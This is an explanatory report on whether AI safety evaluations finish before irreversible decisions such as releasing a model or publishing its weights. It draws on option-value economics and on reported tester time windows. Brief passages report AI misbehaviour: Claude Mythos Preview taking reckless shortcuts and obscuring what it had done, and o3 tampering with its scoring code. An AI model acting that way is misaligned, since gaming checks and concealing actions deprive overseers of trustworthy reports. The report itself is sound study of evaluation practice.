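# AI safety checks that finish after irreversible decisions

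## What it means for a safety check to finish too late

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. Such models can also do harm, so companies, governments and independent groups examine them for dangers. A safety check is any test, review or monitoring result that should inform a decision about a model. Many checks are evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers try to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards, often with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

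These checks take anywhere from a day to several months, but the decisions they should inform can happen much faster. A company can open a model to the public, or post its weights on the internet, in a single day. A check finishes too late when its result arrives after the company has carried out the decision. This does little harm when the company can reverse the decision, but some of these decisions are irreversible, meaning that their main consequences remain whatever anyone learns later.

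### From training to published weights

A developer first trains the model, saving checkpoints along the way. These are intermediate versions that may differ from the one it eventually offers to users. The company's own staff then use the model before outsiders can (internal use). Next, the developer may give it to a few selected customers or testers (partner access), and then to the public through an app or a programming interface that other companies' software can call (general release). Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model (an open-weight model). In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides again between steps whether to continue.

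Few models follow this order exactly. Some developers publish weights on the day of general release, and some models stop partway through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives the dates for one that stopped. Early signs of the model's strength during training led the company to test it for 24 hours before wide internal use, which it had not done with earlier models. Internal use began on February 24. By April 7, six weeks later, the company had decided to offer the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and not to release it generally.

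Each step leaves something that the developer can take back and something that it cannot.

| Step | What the developer can still undo | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the run or delete the weights | Any copy that a thief has taken |
| Internal use | Switch the model off | Damage to systems, leaked data, the model's contribution to later models |
| Partner access | End the partners' access | Whatever the partners have already done with the model |
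| General release | Withdraw the model or change its safeguards for every user | Harm to people; text, images and code that users have saved |
| Publication of weights | Take down the official copy | Every other copy, and whatever people do with it |

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats training as much less reversible than internal use or public access, although training can look like the safest stage because no outsider has touched the model yet. Taking a model off a public interface ends the risk from its users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but someone could still steal the trained model. This argument holds only if the developer keeps the weights. Deleting them would end the exposure, but the developer would lose a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The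 argument also leaves out harm that users have already done. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Using a model only inside the company that built it can still have irreversible effects. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use is upstream of public release. If a company uses its strongest model to speed up its own research, switching that model off later does not remove its work from the models that followed. Internal use can also leak data. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.0002% of its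 outputs, Mythos Preview showed confidential material to staff by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. The company then added safeguards, but they could not have taken the information back if an outsider had already found such a page.

After general release, the company still runs the model on its own computers, so it can send a fix to everyone at once or carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the model or returning users to an earlier version. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. The company loses the ability to take a model back once customers can download it instead of only adapting it on the company's servers.

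In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model named WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. Such sites can remove copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

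Repairs run into the same difficulty because a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, provides for a model that turns out after publication to carry unacceptable risk. The developer no longer controls the model by then, so only "ecosystem-level responses" remain, meaning action by hosting sites, other companies and defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, as work to do before release.

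### Three clocks

Whether a check comes too late, and whether that matters, depends on how long the check takes, when the decision becomes final and how fast harm follows. These timings are separate, and different people control them.

A safety check lasts from the start of testing until it produces a usable result. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government testing institute's review of its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and a report. Tests with some manual probing take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model, can take several weeks. The institute called this scheme a work in progress. Under it, a worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so checks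 take longest for the models where the result matters most. A model that causes no concern clears in a week or two, while one that causes concern at every stage could need a month or more.

The commitment clock runs until the developer cannot change the decision, or in practice will not. It limits the testing window, which is the time testers have with a model before the decision. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the clock runs out once the first outsider finishes downloading them. The moment is harder to pinpoint for a general release. A company can cancel until launch day, but it may already have reserved computing capacity and promised customers a date, and each of these steps makes cancelling harder. Outsiders seldom see these steps, so they usually have to treat the launch date as the moment of commitment, which makes checks look less late than they were.

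The harm clock starts when someone, or the model itself, can begin to do damage. How long the damage continues depends on the detection lag, from the start of a harm to someone noticing it, and the response lag, from noticing it to stopping it. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made 3 million sexualised images of people between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly 270,000 a day, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later the social network X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people digitally. Measured from the start of the group's count, detection and response together took at least eleven days.

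The estimate is rough. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group used an AI tool to work out what share of a sample was sexualised, and that its figure does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok made from a written prompt alone. Even a third of the estimate would be about 90,000 images for each day of delay.

Other harms build slowly. The routes to biological weapons that Anthropic tests for involve many difficult steps, most of them prone to failure, so someone pursuing one would probably need a model's help for much longer than someone who wants a fake photograph. A safety check that finishes a few weeks late might still leave time to intervene against the weapon, though the same delay would be disastrous in the case of the photograph.

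### How to measure lateness

Lateness is the date on which a check starts, plus its duration, plus the time that people need to decide what to do about the result, minus the moment of commitment. In symbols:

*L* = *s* + *d* + *r* − *c*

where *s* is the start, *d* the duration, *r* the time to decide and *c* the moment of commitment. If *L* is positive, the check is late by that many days. If it is negative, there are days to spare.

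If launch day is day 0, a four-week test that begins seven days before launch has *s* = −7, *d* = 28 and *c* = 0. If managers decided immediately, *r* would be 0 and *L* would be −7 + 28 + 0 − 0 = 21, because the result arrives three weeks after launch. But managers need time to decide. Before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use, for instance, Anthropic's testers combined their findings into one recommendation, which the research leadership then reviewed. If a process like that took four days, *L* would rise to 25, and the test would have had to begin 32 days before launch to finish on time.

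Suppose the company also plans to publish the weights on day 30. For that decision, *c* = 30 and *L* = −5, so the same test finishes five days before it. A complaint that a check "came too late" is therefore incomplete unless the decision is named.

The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview ended before wide internal use began and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions, in which the model took reckless shortcuts on tasks and at times tried to obscure what it had done. Anthropic acknowledges that the check did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only under monitoring during internal use. That knowledge came too late for the decision on internal use but in time for the April decision on partner access, and by then the company had adjusted the model's training at several points.

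The case also exposes a weakness of *L*, which measures a check's timing but not its quality. The 24-hour check finished on time because it was short, but it missed things partly because the short window led testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Another reason was that the automated tests could not convincingly imitate the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. A developer can lower *L* without shortening a test by starting it sooner, on a checkpoint. Anthropic did this with its slowest chemical and biological tests. The testers then examined a different version from the one that partners received, and the company relied on quicker automated tests to conclude that the two had comparable capabilities.

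### When a late result still helps

The value of a late result depends on how much harm still lies ahead and whether anyone can stop it. If the model in the worked example runs on the company's own servers and the danger builds over months, a rollback on day 25 prevents most of the damage. If harm instead accumulated at the pace of Grok's images, about 6.8 million images would exist by day 25, and withdrawing the model would not delete those that people had saved. Finishing the test would still be worthwhile because it could prevent another 270,000 the next day. If the weights have been published, no one can recall the copies, but the developer can still use the result to warn hosting sites and defenders and to guide its next model.

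Finishing a safety check early helps only if managers act on the result. Postponing a model to wait for the check also delays the model's benefits, and a developer has to weigh that loss against what the check might reveal.

A late safety check does not by itself show that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about a closely related mismatch in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write τ_capability for the typical interval between consequential changes to the systems in use, and τ_response for the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When τ_capability < τ_response, changes arrive faster than responses, but they argue that safeguards do not necessarily fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer can postpone it until a response is ready. The size of the changes also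 matters, as well as their frequency. They are concerned about repeated lag, where consequential changes go live before anyone can assess or constrain the effects. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure whether developers actually work that way.

Similarly, two releases can both have an *L* of seven days but carry very different risks. A company that ships a small update under unchanged filters and access rules, then finishes its tests a week later, may have run very little risk. But if a company publishes the weights of its strongest model a week before its tests end, it cannot get them back if the tests reveal a serious problem.

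## What theory says about waiting before an irreversible decision

In the 1970s economists asked when it is better to postpone an irreversible decision, and their usual example was wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but it cannot bring the valley back after building. If the government expects to learn more about the valley in the meantime, waiting has a value beyond whatever the wild valley yields this year, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

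Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefits of an activity, which argues for restricting it. In the same year, the economist Claude Henry described the irreversibility effect, which implies that someone who expects better information later should commit to less today. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument for waiting therefore requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, because waiting without that opportunity only postpones the same decision.

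### The argument in two periods

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) analyze the choice of a government that decides now whether to develop a tract of wild land and, if it doesn't, decides again later. Development is permanent. The government knows the present benefits of each choice, but the later benefits depend on something unknown, θ, such as whether a wild plant on the land proves useful. Let *B*₁ stand for present benefits and *B*₂ for later ones, with 0 for wild land and 1 for developed land. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ.

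If the government develops now, the total expected benefit is

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]

Learning θ later makes no difference, because the land is already developed. If the government leaves the land wild but learns nothing, it must later pick whichever use is better on average:

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

If it leaves the land wild and learns θ before deciding again, it can pick the better use in each case:

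*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

This total is never lower than the total without learning, because a government that knows θ can still make the choice it would have made without knowing it. The difference between the two totals is the option value.

Suppose developed land will yield 6 in the later period. Wild land will yield 20 if the plant is useful, which has a probability of one in four, and nothing otherwise. Wild land therefore yields 5 on average, so a government that expects to learn nothing would plan to develop and collect 6. A government that will know by then whether the plant is useful can keep the land wild in a quarter of cases and develop it in the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.5. The option value is the difference between 9.5 and 6, which is 3.5. Developing today makes sense only if it brings in at least 3.5 more in the present period than leaving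 the land alone.

Fisher and Hanemann calculated an option value for a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might allow farmers to plant a perennial crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. A government that ignored it would develop whenever present benefits favoured development by any amount. Option value therefore raises the threshold for taking an irreversible step without ruling it out. In this case, the threshold rose by about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development.

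Publishing a model's weights resembles developing the land. An AI developer that holds the weights back for a month can still publish them then, and a test that finishes in the meantime may change its decision. Expecting a profit from publishing today is therefore not enough reason to do it, because publishing next month might have a higher expected profit.

People seem to follow this logic under controlled conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information participants expected to receive and found strong support for Henry's prediction. Participants made these choices in a laboratory, where no competitor or customer was pressing for an early answer.

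### When better information does not favour caution

The land example has only two choices, to develop or not. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked whether the result still holds when people can also choose how much to commit. He compared pairs of decisions that were identical except for how much the decision-maker would learn before the next decision.

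If it is best to wait for a poor forecast before making an all-or-nothing choice, it is also best to wait for a better one. The same principle holds for a planner who can pave any share of a farming district with highways. The more the planner will learn before the next round of building, the less farmland they should pave now.

Epstein then considered someone who divides a fixed sum between three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Spending is irreversible, but the prospect of learning more does not always lead this person to spend less now. Better information is a reason to save more, because the saver can put the money to better use. But it also makes the saver better off overall, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on the saver's aversion to risk, measured by a number α. Savings rise if α is below 1, fall if it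 is above 1 and stay the same if it equals 1.

Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before news about prices arrives and hires workers afterward. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of more informative news leads the firm to order fewer machines, since it can hire more workers later. If machines and workers are productive only in combination, the firm may order more machines.

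*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as Epstein's more risk-averse savers are, but it holds when information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. Publishing a model's weights seems to meet that condition, because a test result is worth much more to a developer that can still cancel the release than to one whose model is already on thousands of computers. The case for waiting is weaker when the decision is about how much to do, such as how many customers to admit in the first week or how much computing capacity to reserve, because the prospect of better information could justify either a larger or a smaller first step.

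Waiting can have irreversible consequences of its own. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between acting early and waiting when pollutants accumulate, as greenhouse gases do. A government that postpones emission cuts until it knows more may be unable to remove the gases released in the meantime, but if it cuts early, it may spend money it cannot recover on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. Acting early and waiting therefore both have option value.

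Saphores and Carr found that the answer in such cases depends on the type and amount of uncertainty. When uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities work in opposite directions and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, the government should curb emissions immediately. A less permanent measure can also ease the conflict. In the climate model of *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, for example, a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one.

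The same tension arises when a company holds back an AI model. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help defenders repair those flaws. If the company waits and criminals break into a hospital's computers through a flaw that the model would have found, releasing the model a month later does not undo the break-in. Anyone who argues for delay because release is irreversible also has to count the irreversible losses that delay can cause.

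### Where the information comes from

The case for waiting also assumes that information arrives while people wait. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption and defend it for their example, because botanists can study a plant without anyone developing its habitat. In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), they call this "independent learning".

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that societies usually learn about technologies this way. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, its makers and regulators can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. An article in Business and Finance describes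 two inventions of the chemist Thomas Midgley that fit the pattern. Leaded petrol made cars more reliable but caused lead poisoning, and Freon, a key chemical in refrigeration, damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both.

The dilemma weakens the case for simply waiting. If harms become visible only through use, a developer that leaves a model unused for a year may learn little about them. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* analyses the extreme case, in which only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. Its example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

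Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistakes. For an AI developer, this favours general release over publishing the weights. But the dilemma describes a pattern, and it applies to some harms more than others. Testers can find out before release whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but they can learn much less about how it will have affected schools after five years.

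### Two economic models of AI adoption

Two recent papers apply these ideas to AI and reach different conclusions, largely because of where they assume the information comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster leads people to think one is less likely, however many industries have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity but consider it reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

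An industry should switch when its gain from using the new technology now exceeds the expected loss from becoming trapped with it. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year and traps half of the industries that have switched. An industry that switches at the start therefore faces a risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year, of being stuck with a technology whose damage is up to five times what it produces. If no disaster occurs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers the 20% to about 8% after twenty years and about 3% after forty.

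The best path is to start with the industries where damage would be smallest and bring in the others as confidence grows. In the example, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster progress calls for slower adoption. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when the technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

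They also find that private firms adopt the technology too fast, because a firm counts only the damage it will bear itself. Taxes on use or a "regulatory sandbox" could correct this. In a sandbox, industries where the technology would do little damage adopt it freely, and the others wait until the risk has fallen.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the authors stress how uncertain the inputs are. For example, they set the initial 20% at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The periods are long partly because they assumed that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The example doesn't show how many weeks a company should spend testing a particular model, but a company can apply the same reasoning by starting where mistakes do the least lasting damage and widening use as evidence accumulates.

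Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps the possibility of irreversible harm but changes how people learn about it. In his main model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He contrasts this with the "lab learning" in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where evidence arrives without adoption.

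Suppose, in Gans's two-period framework, that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, which has a probability of 26%. The expected result per period is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so nobody should adopt the technology if there is nothing to learn. If the later period counts 0.9 times as much as the present one and a laboratory detects a harm 60% of the time, the best choices are as follows.

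| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best level of use in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Yes | 100% | 0.63 |
| Only from use | No | About 47% | 0.12 |
| In the laboratory | Yes | None | 0.39 |
| In the laboratory | No | None | 0.39 |

When people learn only from use and can stop, full use brings an expected loss of 0.04 in the first period and reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the 74% of cases where it is not, they continue and gain 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 today. The expected total is −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.63. If they cannot stop, full use would bring an expected loss over the two periods, so a partial trial is better because it limits the damage they could be stuck with. When a laboratory can supply the evidence, they should wait for it, because early use would bring an expected loss and no extra information.

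The example starts from a technology that looks slightly bad on average, but Gans also considers one that looks good. If people cannot reverse its adoption, the prospect of learning more about it is a reason to start more slowly, whether they would learn in a laboratory or from use. If they can reverse it, the prospect of learning in a laboratory is no reason to delay, and the prospect of learning from use is a reason to adopt quickly.

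The two papers therefore agree more than their headline conclusions suggest, since both find reasons for caution when adoption is irreversible and looks worthwhile. They disagree about whether a pause produces knowledge. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, rests the case for a pause entirely on the case for learning about harms during it.

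Gans expects laboratory learning to work where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines or building materials, but to work poorly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still alter how people behave once millions use it. He also warns that by the time a harm surfaces, developers may have gone so far with one design that they have no practical alternative, which is Collingridge's dilemma. To address this, he proposes public funding for a variety of designs.

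Safety checks on AI models involve both kinds of learning. Evaluation before release is laboratory learning, and monitoring is learning from use. Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview revealed behaviour that the earlier 24-hour test had missed. Neither paper accounts for a developer's ability, in many cases, to learn from one kind of use before committing to another. Anthropic learned from internal use before it decided on partner access. A developer could likewise learn from general release, which it can withdraw, before irreversibly publishing the weights. Where that is possible, the need to learn from use supports limited, reversible use and gives little support to an immediate irreversible step.

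### A wait-or-release calculation

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule for a firm considering an investment that it cannot reverse: invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A simple version for an AI model needs five quantities. (The letters *d* and *L* have new meanings here. In the formula for lateness they stood for a test's duration and for lateness itself.)

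- *p* is the chance that the model has a severe flaw.
- *d* is the chance that the test finds the flaw if it exists.
- *L* is the loss if the company releases the flawed model before the result arrives.
- *m* is the delay in months.
- *b* is the benefit of having the model in use for one month.

Waiting avoids the loss only if the flaw exists and the test finds it, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It costs *m* × *b* in postponed benefits. The company should wait if

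*p* × *d* × *L* > *m* × *b*

Suppose a company can delay a release by a month to run a test that finds 60% of severe flaws. The delay would cost $10 million, and a release with a severe flaw would cause a $1 billion loss that nobody could reduce afterwards. Waiting breaks even when the chance of a severe flaw is $10 million ÷ (0.6 × $1 billion), or about 1.7%. If the company thinks the chance is higher than that, it should wait.

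Now suppose the company can roll the model back. It releases at once, finishes the test a month later and withdraws the model if the test finds a flaw, which limits the loss to $200 million. Waiting could save only that $200 million, so the break-even chance rises to 10 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or 8.3%. A flaw that the test misses does the same damage whether or not the company waits, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

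The break-even chance also moves with the length and quality of the test.

| Test | No rollback possible (*L* = 1,000) | Rollback possible (*L* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| One month, finds 60% of severe flaws | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| One month, finds 30% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Three months, finds 60% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Three months, finds 90% | 3.3% | 16.7% |

If a model has a 5% chance of a severe flaw and the company plans to publish the weights, the one-month test that finds 60% of flaws saves an expected $30 million and costs $10 million, so the company should hold the weights back. If it plans only a general release that it can withdraw, the test saves an expected $6 million at the same cost, so the company should release the model while the test runs. The company can make a general release of a model while holding back its weights. At these values, waiting is sensible for up to three months before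 publication and about 18 days before general release.

A clean result would make a flaw less likely but would not rule it out. If the chance of a flaw was 5% and a test that catches 60% of flaws found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2.1%. The company could then use the same inequality, with 2.1% in place of 5%, to decide whether a second test was worth another delay.

The calculation assumes that the company acts on a bad result, that the test raises no false alarms, and that the company would otherwise release the model. If the expected loss exceeds everything the model could bring in, the company should not release it untested, even if *b* is large. The calculation also counts only postponed benefits as the cost of delay, which leaves out Kolstad's point. During a delay, attackers could exploit flaws that the model would have helped to repair or, as opponents of delay often argue,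 a less careful rival could take the lead. If a month's delay carried a 1% chance of an irreversible $500 million loss from such causes, the cost of waiting would rise from $10 million to $15 million, and the break-even chance without rollback would be 2.5%.

### The values that theory cannot supply

The inequality is easy to apply once someone has values for *p*, *d* and *L*, but no theory can provide them. If the break-even is 1.7%, a manager who puts *p* at 1% and one who puts it at 3% would make opposite decisions, and evidence probably could not settle a disagreement that small. Past releases offer some guidance on *p*, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, which is often the reason for testing it. A record with no disasters is also weak evidence when disasters are rare. If 2% of releases had a severe flaw, 30 releases would still include no severe flaws more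 than half the time.

To know *d*, testers would need to know how many flaws they missed, which they learn only if those flaws surface later. The value also varies by type of flaw, because a test that reliably catches one jailbreak may be useless against a behaviour that appears only in long working sessions.

*L* depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $1,000 million loss, its own break-even chance without rollback is 16.7% instead of 1.7%. If the chance is between those two figures, the company does best by releasing at once, even though waiting is best for everyone together. Acemoglu and Lensman describe this problem for whole industries. The benefit also depends on whose gains are counted. Users may gain much more from a month of access than the company earns, and including their gains would favour an earlier release.

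For the worst outcomes, people disagree even about the order of magnitude of *L*. If *L* is $100 billion, a hundred times the figure in the example, the break-even chance is 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. No developer can show by testing that a model's chance of a severe flaw is below that, so anyone who accepts so high a value will nearly always favour waiting for a useful test. Someone who considers such losses far-fetched will often favour releasing the same model, even if both accept the theory.

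## How much time testers had before models were released

How likely testers are to find a severe flaw depends partly on how long they have with the model. Developers sometimes report this time in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, and outside evaluators sometimes include it in their own reports.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest collection of these figures. An AI model drafted it, and miclchen then spot-checked and corrected the draft. Other sources confirm some of the entries. OpenAI (2025) gives 15 days for METR's work on its o3 and o4-mini models, and a copy of a METR page kept by the Longterm Wiki confirms the one-week figure for GPT-4.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) confirms that two testers had less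 than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the other entries rest on the collection's quotations from system cards and METR's reports.

The last column below converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time reported | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
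| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from 10 July | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
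| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, on two checkpoints | 6 |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

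Even the published figures can be ambiguous, because "days" may mean calendar days or working days. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. For Opus 4.5, eight calendar days from 13 November would have ended on the 20th, leaving one working day before the Monday launch, while eight working days would have ended on launch day.

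METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the table does not show a steady decline. UK AISI's most recent period with an Anthropic model was its shortest in the table, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Testers also do different work, so SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 don't show that OpenAI gave everyone less time than before.

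For newer models, the date of an evaluation is easier to find than its length. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June without stating how long it had the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, including one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026 and carried out in partnership with Anthropic, but the list gives no durations. Google said only that the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 lasted "a number of weeks".

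More testers are gaining access to models, but that doesn't necessarily give them more days with each one. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

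### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days with o3. People involved said the work was less thorough and lacked sufficient resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

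OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the newspaper's sources also complained that it had run them only on older, less capable models. These tests require custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning (extra training on chosen material). A former technical employee told the newspaper that it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the version that users would receive.

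OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required tests such as fine-tuning, and said it followed best practices and documented them openly.

The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 probably aren't comparable, because the first figure covers the whole effort on GPT-4 and the second is how long individual testers had o3. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launch, but it did not say how long each of them had the model. For o3, OpenAI ran automated evaluations throughout training and again on the versions it was considering for launch, so its own testing lasted longer than any outsider's.

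Outside testers had also had little time with earlier models. In September 2024, METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days and finished testing three days before launch. Outside red-teamers started testing GPT-4o in early March 2024 and continued until late June, about six weeks after its public release on 13 May.

METR's own account supports the complaint about o3, though. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. METR expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, so its results are better read as a minimum for what o3 can do.

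METR still learned a good deal in the time it had. In a task that involved making a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the code that measured its score in 5 of 24 attempts. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that such behaviour might not show in its outputs. A short test can therefore show that a model misbehaves, but it can't rule out worse behaviour.

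Fifteen months later, in July 2026, testers made a similar complaint in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited the number of requests on that connection. They soon reached the limit and could not run large tests before launch.

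Money also limits what testers can do in the time available. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited connections to the arrangement being voluntary. Companies choose whether to give evaluators access to their private models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This would also make testers reluctant to complain by name, which may be why Axios did not identify the people who complained about time. Without the names of the testers or the models, nobody can tell how common the problem is, but the three to eight days in the table's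 2026 entries fit the description.

### The norm of 20 business days

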